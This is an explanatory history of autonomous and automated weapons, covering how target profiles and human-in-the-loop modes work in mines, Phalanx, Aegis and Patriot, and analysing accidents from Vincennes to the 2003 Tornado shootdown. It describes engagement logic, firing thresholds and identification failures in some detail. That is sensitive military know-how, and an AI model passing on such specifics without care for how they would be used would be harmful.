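# Early autonomous weapons, from Patriot and cluster munitions to AI-enabled systems

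## What a weapon does when it chooses its own target

The term "autonomous weapon system" most commonly means a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Selecting a target means singling out a particular object for attack, and engaging it means applying force to it. Weapons that arguably fit this description include naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles, drones that search for radar stations and dive into them, and even mines. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and much of the debate has been about which weapons the description covers.

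Sources disagree about whether autonomous weapons already exist. Scharre and Horowitz wrote that they "generally do not exist today" in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. Canellas and Haga say they "are already here", citing Phalanx, a US Navy gun from the 1970s that can search for, track and fire on missiles by itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also holds that they exist. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists mines, close-in ship defences and certain armed drones among the autonomous weapons already in use.

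Scharre and Horowitz count the defensive guns as a notable exception, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. But their reason for treating the guns as an exception is doubtful. They start from the premise that autonomous weapons mostly lie in the future, and infer that any definition covering large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong. That reasoning makes it nearly impossible for existing weapons to count as evidence against the premise. A fairer test would examine what people and the machine each do in an attack before deciding whether to call the weapon autonomous.

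### From detection to firing

The engagement sequence is the series of steps in an attack, from searching for a target to checking whether the shot worked. *Introduction*, a training text for US naval officers that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, opens with an example. An officer is on watch aboard a guided-missile cruiser at two in the morning when a receiver picks up a radar emission and matches it against stored radar types. The ship's own radar then finds a faint return on the same bearing, which fixes the contact's position. The equipment classifies the emission as coming from an attack aircraft able to carry anti-ship missiles, and a second radar tracks the aircraft's course, speed and height.

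Then the aircraft's radar switches from searching to following a single target, a sign that a missile launch is near. The officer judges that this shows hostile intent under the rules of engagement, picks a surface-to-air missile and authorises its release. A computer has already worked out where missile and aircraft will meet. After the warhead goes off, the ship's radar tracks the wreckage into the sea, which confirms that the aircraft was destroyed.

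Machines do most of the tasks in this story, but the officer judges intent, chooses the weapon and gives permission to fire. Now suppose the same ship has a gun that the crew sets to fire at anything fast and inbound.

| Step | What people do in advance | What the machine does in the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Search and detection | Choose the sector to cover and when to switch the gun on | Sweeps the sector with radar and registers returns |
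| Tracking | Design and test the tracking software | Measures range, speed and course over and over |
| Identification | Decide that "fast and inbound" will stand for "enemy missile", and set the speed limit | Compares each track with the limits |
| Selection | Fix an order of priority, such as nearest first | Singles out one track |
| Firing | Give standing permission by choosing the automatic mode | Computes the aim and opens fire |
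| Checking the result | Set the conditions for ceasing fire | Registers whether the track is still there, then fires again or moves on |

Nothing in the right-hand column corresponds to the officer's judgement about hostile intent. Instead, the crew assumed, perhaps hours earlier, that nothing friendly would approach the ship at that speed. A friendly jet returning at that speed would meet the rule just as a missile would.

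In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) finds that the word "selection" covers two steps. People choose a category of target, and the machine finds an instance of it. Selection is therefore fully automated if the word means only the second step, but never if it also includes the human choice of category. Sari compares this with how NATO staffs prepare a planned attack. They put candidate targets through intelligence checks, legal review and a series of lists, and the attacking unit must still confirm that the object in front of it is the one on the list. An autonomous weapon can take over only some of this work, mostly the matching near the end.

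The delay between activation and strike has legal consequences. The ICRC wants commanders to assess, when they activate the weapon, whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful, over the whole area and period of its operation. Sari argues that this cannot be enough, because the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object under attack, and nobody knows at activation which one that will be. The ICRC accepts that the specific target is unknown at activation, and concludes that users must limit targets, area and time tightly enough to make an advance assessment possible.

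### The target profile

The rule "fast and inbound" is a target profile, a sensor pattern that people set in advance and the weapon treats as a target. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British weapons policy group, built an account of autonomy around this idea in *Target profiles* (2019). An artillery crew judges that the target is at a certain place and fires there, which Moyes describes as applying force to a "where and when". The crew of a weapon with a target profile instead applies force to a "what". It can therefore attack things whose position it does not know, including things that have not yet arrived, but it gives up control over exactly where and when force will fall.

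The pattern that triggers a weapon never matches the intended target perfectly. Moyes illustrates this with mines. An anti-personnel mine might go off under more than 10 kilograms of pressure, which can come from a soldier, a child or a goat. An anti-vehicle mine that needs more than 150 kilograms has a narrower target profile, but a school bus would still set it off. A designer can narrow the profile further, but the weapon will then miss real targets whose signal is slightly off. A cruder profile misses fewer real targets but hits more unintended ones, so users have to be stricter about where they put the weapon. For example, military and civilian vehicle engines both give off heat, so a weapon that attacks hot engines may be tolerable in an empty desert but dangerous on a busy road.

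A landmine follows a single if-then rule and detonates if the weight on it falls within a set range. More elaborate weapons use the same principle. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) traced target recognition software back to the 1970s and found that it had relied on pattern matching ever since. The software compares sensor data with stored signatures: shape and height for tanks, speed or radio emissions for missiles, sound for submarines. It ignores whatever does not match. This is a very crude form of distinction, and Boulanin and Verbruggen report that false detections rise sharply in bad weather or against a cluttered background.

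### In, on and out of the loop

A target profile describes what a weapon will attack. Whether anyone can prevent a particular attack is a separate matter, and the usual vocabulary for it speaks of a person's place in a control loop. Scharre and Horowitz define the terms by the selection and engagement of specific targets:

- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has decided to attack. US policy calls such a weapon semi-autonomous.
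- With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Such a weapon is operator-supervised.
- With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and engages by itself and nobody is in a position to intervene.

The cruiser's officer is in the loop, while the gun's crew is on the loop as long as someone is watching the display with a hand near the switch. The same equipment can be used either way, and a crew that approves each shot on a quiet day may switch to automatic mode when several missiles arrive at once.

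The value of human supervision depends on how much time the supervisor has to act. Canellas and Haga cite a German vehicle-protection system that launches a fragmentation grenade at an incoming missile in under 400 milliseconds. No crew member can assess a shot and veto it that quickly. Scharre and Horowitz concede that, with defensive systems in general, the supervisor may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement and can only stop the system from going on to others. They give some weight to the crew's being close enough to physically disable the weapon. That is a real safeguard against a long malfunction, but it does little to protect whoever the first shot hits.

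### Automatic, automated, autonomous

People who write about these weapons disagree about what "automatic," "automated" and "autonomous" mean. Scharre and Horowitz describe one convention that ranks the terms by the machine's complexity. A tripwire or a toaster is automatic, because it responds mechanically to one input. A programmable thermostat is automated, because it follows more elaborate rules. A machine is autonomous only if it learns or directs itself in ways an engineer could not predict from reading the code.

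Boulanin and Verbruggen found that experts disagree about the boundaries, both within and between their communities, and that the boundaries are hard to measure in practice. Some specialists treat an autonomous system as a more capable automated one. Others say the two must differ in kind. The defence analyst Andrew Williams, whom Boulanin and Verbruggen quote, calls a system autonomous only if it can understand "higher-level intent" and choose its own course of action. The gun in the example follows fixed rules, so it isn't autonomous by Williams's standard, but it is by the ICRC's because no person picks the track it fires on.

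If only learning machines count as autonomous, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover existing arsenals, and Moyes suspects that some states were wary of a broad definition for this reason. Moyes does not distinguish between automatic and autonomous weapons, because both go from sensor reading to force without a person in between. He accepts that predictability matters, whichever word is used.

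Scharre and Horowitz clear up much of the confusion about autonomy by separating three properties: how much the person does, how complex the machine is, and which function the machine performs. These vary independently. A mine and a toaster are both simple, and both run without human input once someone has set them, but only the mine is meant to kill. A modern air-to-air missile is far more complex than a mine, yet a pilot normally chooses its target. The MQ-4C Triton, a US surveillance drone in Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey, can plan its own route and classify what it detects, but it carries no weapon. Calling any of these machines "autonomous" without naming the function tells the reader very little.

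### Mines and homing torpedoes

The contact mine, one of the oldest cases, explodes when something strikes it. People choose its location, but not its victim or the moment it explodes. The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. Scharre and Horowitz would leave them out of the discussion, arguing that a mine is simple and therefore predictable, stays where it is, and usually has a known position. They add that control over a mine depends on keeping accurate records and holding the ground, which armies do not always manage. Even if a mine works predictably, its users may not be able to predict who will set it off. The ICRC notes that armed forces used mines with far fewer restrictions than other weapons of this type, and that the humanitarian consequences led many states to ban anti-personnel mines.

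The German *Zaunkönig* (Wren), a homing torpedo of the Second World War, ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on two underwater microphones, which steered it towards the noise of a ship's propeller. A submarine crew found a ship before firing at it, so the torpedo determined only the last part of its course. The mechanism could have steered it towards another ship nearby, but the torpedo kept to the crew's target because the crew aimed well and it had little room to stray. Scharre and Horowitz therefore classify the Wren as a weapon with a human in the loop, and they stress that this classification depends as much on how crews used it as on its technology.

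The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, short for "encapsulated torpedo", combined a mine with a homing torpedo, so a crew no longer chose which ship to attack. According to the National Research Council's *U.S. Naval Mines and Mining* (2001), designers developed it in the 1970s against fast, deep-running submarines, and the Navy meant to lay it mainly in allied and international waters to counter Soviet nuclear submarines. It floated at a mooring in 150 to 600 feet of water with a Mark 46 torpedo inside. According to the VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, passive sonar detected a passing vessel, a computer distinguished submarines from surface ships by their sound, and the mine released its torpedo only against submerged targets. If the computer could not also distinguish friendly submarines from hostile ones, friendly submarines had to keep clear of the minefield.

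People chose where to place a CAPTOR mine and what class of target it would attack. The mine determined whether a sound came from that class of target, when to attack, and, through its torpedo, where to strike. Scharre and Horowitz accept that such a mine in effect selects and engages targets on its own, and consider it closer to a drone that searches for targets than to an ordinary mine. Their definition of an autonomous weapon therefore covers a weapon designed about forty years before they wrote.

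CAPTOR is weaker evidence for the opposite claim than it looks, though, because during the Cold War it was never used in a campaign that would have shown how well it classified real traffic. The National Research Council noted in 2001 that the US Navy had not attempted significant mining since it closed Haiphong and other North Vietnamese harbours in 1972.

The Navy withdrew CAPTOR in 2001 and began a successor, Hammerhead, in 2018, according to Seapower's *Navy Is Pushing Advances in Offensive Mine Warfare*. A current contract covers 188 Hammerhead mines, with work due to finish by October 2028, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy expands production of GDMS Hammerhead undersea warfare system*. Unlike CAPTOR, Hammerhead has a remote-control capability, Marine Technology Magazine (2024) reports. That might put a person back on the loop, at least while a signal can reach the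 mine, but Military & Aerospace Electronics lists among Hammerhead's merits that it works where communications are limited.

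## Automatic defence of ships, 1980 to 1996

CAPTOR's designers automated the attack because nobody would be near the mine when a submarine came past. Warships have crews aboard, but navies automated ship defence because an anti-ship missile can arrive before people have identified it. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that most existing weapons able to acquire and engage targets on their own are defensive, and that armed forces intend them to fire without human intervention only when people would be too slow.

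### The seconds available

The curve of the earth hides a missile flying a few metres above the waves until it is about 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres) from the ship, according to Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001) in *Integrated Ship Defense*. They worked on the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which links the sensors and short-range weapons of carriers and amphibious ships. A supersonic missile travelling at half a nautical mile per second covers that distance in 20 seconds. A manual decision typically takes 15 seconds, which leaves 5 seconds before impact, with the missile 4.6 kilometres away.

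The crew could still launch an interceptor, but probably only one. According to the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001), the Rolling Airframe Missile, a short-range interceptor, takes about 3 seconds to fly 0.8 kilometres and 10 seconds to fly 5 kilometres. If launched 5 seconds before the attacker was due to hit, it would meet the attacker a little over a kilometre from the ship. The launcher fires one missile every 3 seconds, so a second shot would come too late. On the same figures, a system that fired as soon as the attacker came within range could launch about four interceptors in time.

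Those extra shots greatly improve the ship's chance of escaping undamaged. If one shot stops a missile with probability P, then M shots stop it with probability 1 − (1 − P)^M, and a ship that fires M shots at each of N missiles escapes undamaged with probability (1 − (1 − P)^M)^N. If P is 0.8 and two missiles arrive together, the ship's chance of escaping both is 0.64 with one shot at each, 0.92 with two and 0.98 with three.

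The argument for automation based on speed is much weaker for slower missiles. A missile flying at Mach 0.9 takes about a minute to cover the same 10 nautical miles, so a 15-second decision leaves 45 seconds. When an Iraqi jet attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987, killing 37 sailors, its two Exocet missiles took almost two minutes to cover 20 nautical miles, according to Station HYPO, a naval blog. Stark carried an automatic gun, but the crew had left it on standby. They had time to make a decision but did not realise soon enough that they needed to. This also supports automation, but because of human inattention rather than missile speed.

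### Phalanx

The gun on Stark was a Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20-millimetre cannon with its own search and tracking radars. The Navy first installed it in 1980, on the carrier USS Coral Sea, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file. The National Research Council calls the original version "completely autonomous", in contrast to later versions that the Navy connected to ships' combat systems. The phrase therefore seems to describe the gun's independence from the ship's other equipment rather than from a human operator.

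A Phalanx engagement begins when the search radar gives the computer a contact's range, bearing, speed and heading. To judge whether the contact is a threat, the computer checks whether it is closing on the ship, could hit the ship from its present course, and is moving at a speed between a minimum and a maximum. Phalanx does not interrogate the contact for a friend-or-foe signal.

The tracking radar then takes over the contact, the mount swings round, and the gun opens fire once the target is in range. Phalanx's novel feature was closed-loop spotting. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, the radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target, so the computer can measure how far the stream of fire is missing by and correct the aim while the gun is still shooting. The computer also performs the kill assessment and ceases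 fire when it registers that the target is gone. The radar then goes back to searching.

The gun has only seconds to stop a missile. The National Research Council gives its range as 300 metres to 5 kilometres. The supersonic missile in the earlier example crosses that band in about 5 seconds, enough time for a gun firing 4,500 rounds a minute to fire about 380 rounds. A Mach 0.9 missile takes about 15 seconds. The useful time is shorter, because the gun has little effect beyond a few kilometres or within half a kilometre.

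The crew chooses between two main modes. In manual mode the computer does everything up to recommending fire, and an operator in the ship's combat information centre or at a local panel fires the gun. In automatic mode the computer also fires the gun. An operator can override it and break off the engagement, but has little time to do so in 5 seconds. The crew's main decision is therefore when to switch to automatic, given what else might be flying or floating nearby while the gun is in that mode.

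### Aegis and its written rules

Phalanx covers only the last few kilometres around a ship. Aegis, the radar, computer and missile system that the US Navy has put on its cruisers and destroyers since 1983, reaches into airspace that airliners use. Judging targets by movement alone would be reckless there, and Aegis has several modes that let crews choose how much of the work to automate. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes most of these modes, and Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes the semi-automatic one.

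| Mode | What the computer does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays radar tracks and the data on them | Identifies the track, prepares the shot and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Completes the solution and fires |
| Auto SM | Picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew | Orders the launch of a Standard Missile |
| Auto-Special | Picks out tracks that meet the rules and fires at them | Watches, and can halt the engagement |

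Crews can also automate identification separately from firing. One set of rules sends friend-or-foe queries to every track in a given area, another labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile, and a third clears clutter from the display.

The Navy calls such rules doctrine statements. Each is a list of conditions that officers write or approve beforehand and then switch on for a particular sector around the ship. Ousborne, in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993), argued for managing weapons with "preestablished doctrine" instead of reacting to each threat in real time. The paper also describes the coastal waters where the Navy expected to fight as full of commercial aircraft and merchant ships. A busy sky complicates the argument because it makes quick human judgement harder, but also makes it harder to write a safe rule in advance.

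Prengaman and colleagues give a sample statement for the Ship Self-Defense System, the non-Aegis counterpart. Under it, Phalanx fires automatically at any airborne radar track that moves at 500 knots or more and that the system has labelled "unknown" or worse. For the Rolling Airframe Missile, the sample also seems to require one failed reply to a military friend-or-foe query, which it does not require for Phalanx. The crew therefore relies largely on the speed threshold and on choosing the right sector to avoid hitting a friend.

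The designers also set limits on how often the system could act on a false track. The software scores each track by the logarithm of the average number of hours between false tracks of that quality, so a track from a radar that produces one false track a day starts at 1.38. Further detections raise the score and misses lower it, and the system fires only when the score passes a threshold. The Navy keeps the thresholds secret, but Prengaman and colleagues report that its ship-defence engineers generally accept false automatic engagements by the gun ten times as often as by a missile. Officers can also choose a "sensitive" setting, in which the system fires sooner on weaker evidence.

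This is careful engineering, but it deals with only one of the two errors that Prengaman and colleagues describe. A high score means that an object is really there, but the system still depends on identification to determine whether it is hostile.

One clear advantage of fixed rules is that engineers can trace why a given input produced a given output, both before and after an accident. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that this is possible with Aegis because it runs on deterministic if-then code. Crews also test their rules on real traffic. According to *Army of None*, when an Aegis ship arrives in a new area, it sails for a while with the radar on and the doctrine active but the weapons disabled, so that sailors can see what the ship would have fired at under their rules.

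Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, though the captain can delegate this in writing to the tactical action officer on watch. Captain Galluch, who had eighteen years' experience when he took command of the destroyer USS Ramage, told Scharre that he would sail for months in the Persian Gulf with doctrine tested and ready but not active. He thought manual control was good enough against one or two missiles, but could fail when ten or twelve people on watch were controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats while cruise missiles came in from several directions.

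Galluch had a crew demonstrate each mode in a simulator. The manual shot took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto took less than half as long. In Auto-Special the missiles launched within a few seconds, but only after the tactical action officer had turned a key that physically connects the firing circuit. The officer turned it back as soon as the missiles had launched. In the last run the crew destroyed their own missile in flight. These safeguards are stronger than a screen and a stop button, but they depend on the officer having time to turn the key. A demonstration with one simulated threat is also weak evidence of how a tired watch would behave in the sort of battle Galluch described.

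### USS Vincennes, 1988

In the worst accident involving Aegis, people made the decision to fire. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner climbed along its normal route towards the ship while transmitting a civilian identification code. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter, reported that it was descending, and sent warnings that received no reply. The captain then ordered a missile launch, which killed all 290 people on the airliner.

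Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly, and the Navy's own investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing. Their claim is fair for the sensors, but the displays gave altitude only as a number, so a sailor had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was rising or falling. The investigation led to recommendations for changing the displays.

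Accounts differ on why the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14. According to *Army of None*, a real F-14 took off close to the airliner, and the crew confused the two tracks. Fogarty's investigation pointed instead to an operator who had apparently left the friend-or-foe reader aimed at the airport after the airliner had gone, and picked up a military code from an aircraft on the ground. The official explanation deserves more weight because it draws on the ship's recordings.

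Scharre concludes that more automation might have helped, because a system following well-written doctrine should not have fired on an aircraft flying an airline route with a civilian code. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, similarly blames the overloaded commanders and suggests that better data processing might have prevented the attack. The sample rule for the Ship Self-Defense System gives them some support, because the airliner was flying at under 400 knots, well below the rule's 500-knot minimum.

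But even when an automatic firing mode correctly holds its fire, the captain can still fire. The modes in the table add ways to launch a missile, and none lets the computer block a launch. Work's suggestion is therefore the better one: the crew lacked help in reading the evidence, such as a display that made the climb obvious. The flight lasted about seven minutes, long enough to check a track more than once, although the crew spent those minutes in a gun battle and remembered what had happened to Stark.

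Kahn and colleagues use Vincennes to show that training people to be sceptical of a machine does not guarantee good judgement under stress. They contrast the Navy's emphasis on human decisions with the Army's habit of trusting Patriot, a land-based missile system with similar modes. But the Navy's scepticism also carried a risk. They quote a 1991 training manual that warns sailors that friend-or-foe equipment may malfunction, but adds that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that advice would treat an unknown track much as the sample rule does automatically.

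### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at the battleship USS Missouri, which was shelling Iraqi positions in Kuwait. The missile passed close behind the battleship, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* puts the Phalanx accident later that afternoon, after Gloucester had left, though accounts of the war often place it in the same attack.

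The second alarm was false. The crew of the destroyer HMS Exeter saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned the other ships of a likely missile. Missouri fired chaff, clouds of metallic strips that give a missile's radar something else to home in on. The chaff came down between Missouri and the frigate USS Jarrett, whose crew had already set their Phalanx to engage automatically. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of the rounds hit Missouri, which was beyond the chaff, but nobody died.

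Of the accidents in this period, this one comes closest to what critics of autonomous weapons fear, because no person approved the target. It also fits the first kind of error that Prengaman and colleagues describe, a track with no real threat behind it. Besides the failure of the threat test, one ship released a decoy in front of another ship's automatic gun, apparently without anyone allowing for how the two would interact. The test used only the target's movement, so it did not protect a friendly ship on the far side of the target.

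### Yugiri, 1996

On 4 June 1996, during a multinational exercise west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was practising with its Phalanx gun while a US Navy A-6 Intruder towed a target on a long cable. The gun hit the aircraft instead of the target. Both crew members ejected and survived.

The investigation concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire while the A-6 was still within the area the gun could engage. The immediate failure was therefore human, one of timing and of the exercise's safety rules. The error was so dangerous because Phalanx selects targets by their movement, and it could not distinguish the aircraft from the target it was towing on the same course at the same speed. Once the officer had authorised the gun to fire, Phalanx selected the A-6 instead of the towed target, with no person in the loop for that choice.

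### On land, and at sea since 2022

In the mid-2000s the US Army began using Phalanx on land to protect bases in Iraq from rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. NavWeaps, a naval weapons reference site, describes the land version, C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), as a Phalanx with a generator and a control station on a trailer. A shell in flight is a narrow target profile in one respect, since no civilian object follows the same arc. But the surroundings are more dangerous than at sea, because friendly helicopters use the same airspace and rounds that miss come down where people live. The Army therefore uses ammunition that destroys itself in flight, which addresses the danger from stray rounds that Missouri faced.

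The naval gun also changed from 1999, when the Navy began fitting Block 1B, a version with an infrared camera for use against small boats, helicopters and slow aircraft. The National Research Council lists this camera as "man-in-the-loop", and RTX's *Last line of defense*, a page from the manufacturer's parent company, says that operators can use the new control stations to identify targets by eye before engaging. The Navy gave operators this way to check as the gun's targets came to include things that resemble civilian traffic. Many fishing boats and helicopters approach ships slowly, whereas few harmless objects fly at them at 600 knots.

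Recent fighting has made both halves of this history more relevant. In January 2024, according to US officials, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile that Houthi forces in Yemen had fired and that had come within about a mile of the ship. Even a subsonic missile covers that distance in 5 or 6 seconds. NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-systems command, had such situations in mind when it described these guns in 2025 as built to respond faster than humans can react. Houthi forces also attack ships with propeller-driven drones that fly at about 100 knots. A minimum target speed of 500 knots would exclude these drones, while a minimum low enough to include them would also include light aircraft and helicopters. The argument that humans react too slowly largely doesn't apply to a single slow drone.

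A long run of safe operation also ended in the Red Sea. *Army of None* reported in 2018 that nothing like the Vincennes incident had happened in nearly thirty years, and credited the Navy's training and its tight control over firing. On 22 December 2024 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 from the carrier they were escorting and fired at a second, having mistaken the jets for incoming missiles. Both aviators in the first jet ejected and survived. People gave the order to fire, after the group had spent weeks preparing for missiles and drones that left them little time to decide.

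## Patriot, 1991 to 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. Its crews can choose from much the same modes as Aegis crews, but far fewer people watch the screens. The Army put Patriot into service in January 1984. Its designers designed it to counter Soviet aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and they expected each battery to run for only a few hours before moving on.

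In the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq, Patriot crews guarded bases, ports and troops against ballistic missiles, sometimes for days without a break. In 1991, one battery failed to fire at a missile that killed 28 soldiers. In 2003, crews committed fratricide by mistakenly shooting down two friendly jets, one British and one American.

### The battery and its crew

According to the US General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a battery in the 1991 war consisted of one radar, eight launchers, a communications group and an engagement control station. The radar searched for targets, tracked them and supported the interception. About six batteries made up a battalion, whose control centre coordinated them and linked them to higher command.

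The control station is a van with two people at the consoles. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a course presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes their jobs. The tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage. The tactical control assistant helps identify tracks and fires the missile. Their displays mark friendly tracks in green, unknown ones in amber and hostile ones in red.

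Patriot's computer makes the first classification of each object the radar detects. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), it calculates the object's altitude, speed and path from repeated radar returns, and uses them to distinguish aircraft from missiles and one kind of missile from another. For a ballistic missile, it also predicts where the missile will land. The battery also sends a friend-or-foe query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. This gives Patriot some protection against firing at a friendly jet that moves like a missile, which Phalanx lacks because it judges only movement. But if the transponder fails, the computer counts the lack of a reply as a sign of a hostile missile.

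### Two modes, one of them borrowed

In semi-automatic mode the computer identifies and ranks threats, but the battery does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort the interceptor in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he recalls asking one of the contractor's engineers where the logic of the automatic mode came from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would be little else to hit and commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot works much lower, in airspace that friendly aircraft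 also use.

Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it has few points at which an operator can influence the computer's choices while leaving it to do the rest. Early studies also found the logic "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous tracks poorly. The Army therefore told crews not to use the automatic mode when Patriot entered service.

This changed when upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to intercept ballistic missiles. Hawley says that such engagements are too complex and too fast for a person to take part in each step. Bertuccelli's rough timings suggest that people have somewhat more time. They allow 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 to verify and identify the track, and 20 to choose a launcher and load data into the interceptor, a total of 50 to 100 seconds. The Al Samoud, a short-range Iraqi missile, flew for three to four minutes,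 so a crew facing one might have time to check it, at least if other sensors reported the launch promptly. The crew might not have time if several missiles came at once, the case in which Hawley too favours a high level of automation.

### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

On the day of the accident between Jarrett and Missouri, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire. GAO traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

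To confirm that an object was a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. The radar then processed only the returns from a small region, called the range gate, around that point. If the object was inside the gate, the computer treated it as a Scud and kept tracking it. If the gate was in the wrong place, the computer ignored the Scud's returns.

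The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To predict a position, the computer had to convert that count into seconds. One tenth has infinitely many digits in binary, as one third does in decimal, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the conversion cut off the rest.

The resulting error was about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth of a second counted. There are 3.6 million tenths of a second in 100 hours, so after that long the error came to

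3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

A Scud flies so fast that a third of a second matters a great deal. GAO calculated how far the gate would move from the target as the battery kept running:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
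| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere, GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the last distance about 575 metres. The difference does not affect the conclusion. Patriot lost its target once the gate had shifted by half its width, which happened after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

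The Army knew about the problem. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to running time, so Army officials could have calculated the 20-hour limit by simple multiplication, but GAO found that they never did. They assumed that nobody else ran a battery for as long as the Israelis had. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users that "very long run times" could cause trouble, without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so a crew that knew the limit could have protected itself. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

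An operator's power to veto a launch was useless here because the computer had no confirmed target. The staff who maintained the software, far from the van, could have prevented the deaths by telling the crew how many hours the system could run before it needed a restart.

### The disputed score of 1991

President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, that the system had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds. In 1992 a congressional panel concluded that it had shot down no more than four of 47, according to MIT Technology Review. The magazine credits Theodore Postol, an MIT professor of science, technology and national security policy, with the first analyses to expose Patriot's poor performance.

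Good recordings might have settled the matter, but Patriot had no built-in recorder in 1991. According to GAO, US commanders had portable recorders but chose not to connect them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and their data revealed the clock error.

Hawley writes that Patriot's apparent success in 1991 made the Army complacent and then led to unwarranted reliance on the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft during the war. In 1992 he urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious with that mode, and wrote a paper summarising the research on people and automation. The warnings had no effect, and the Army went on to shorten crew training and staff the consoles with less experienced soldiers.

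Further warnings came from exercises. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 evaluation, and that simulated attacks on friendly forces occurred again in an April 2002 exercise.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

For the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States deployed up to 40 Patriot batteries, and four allies deployed another 22. The batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

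Early on 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The aircraft, the second of a pair, was flying at the published speed and height and had just started its descent at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on the display that meant an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent a friend-or-foe query and got no reply. They fired, killing the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

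*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) gives the findings of the British inquiry. The inquiry had both US and British witness statements and found no single cause. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no cockpit warning, so the crew did not know they needed to follow the procedures for flying without one. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The planners of the return route had not allowed for the locations of the Patriot batteries.

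The inquiry also criticised the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile, which programmers had based on the many types available worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The criteria were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met them too.
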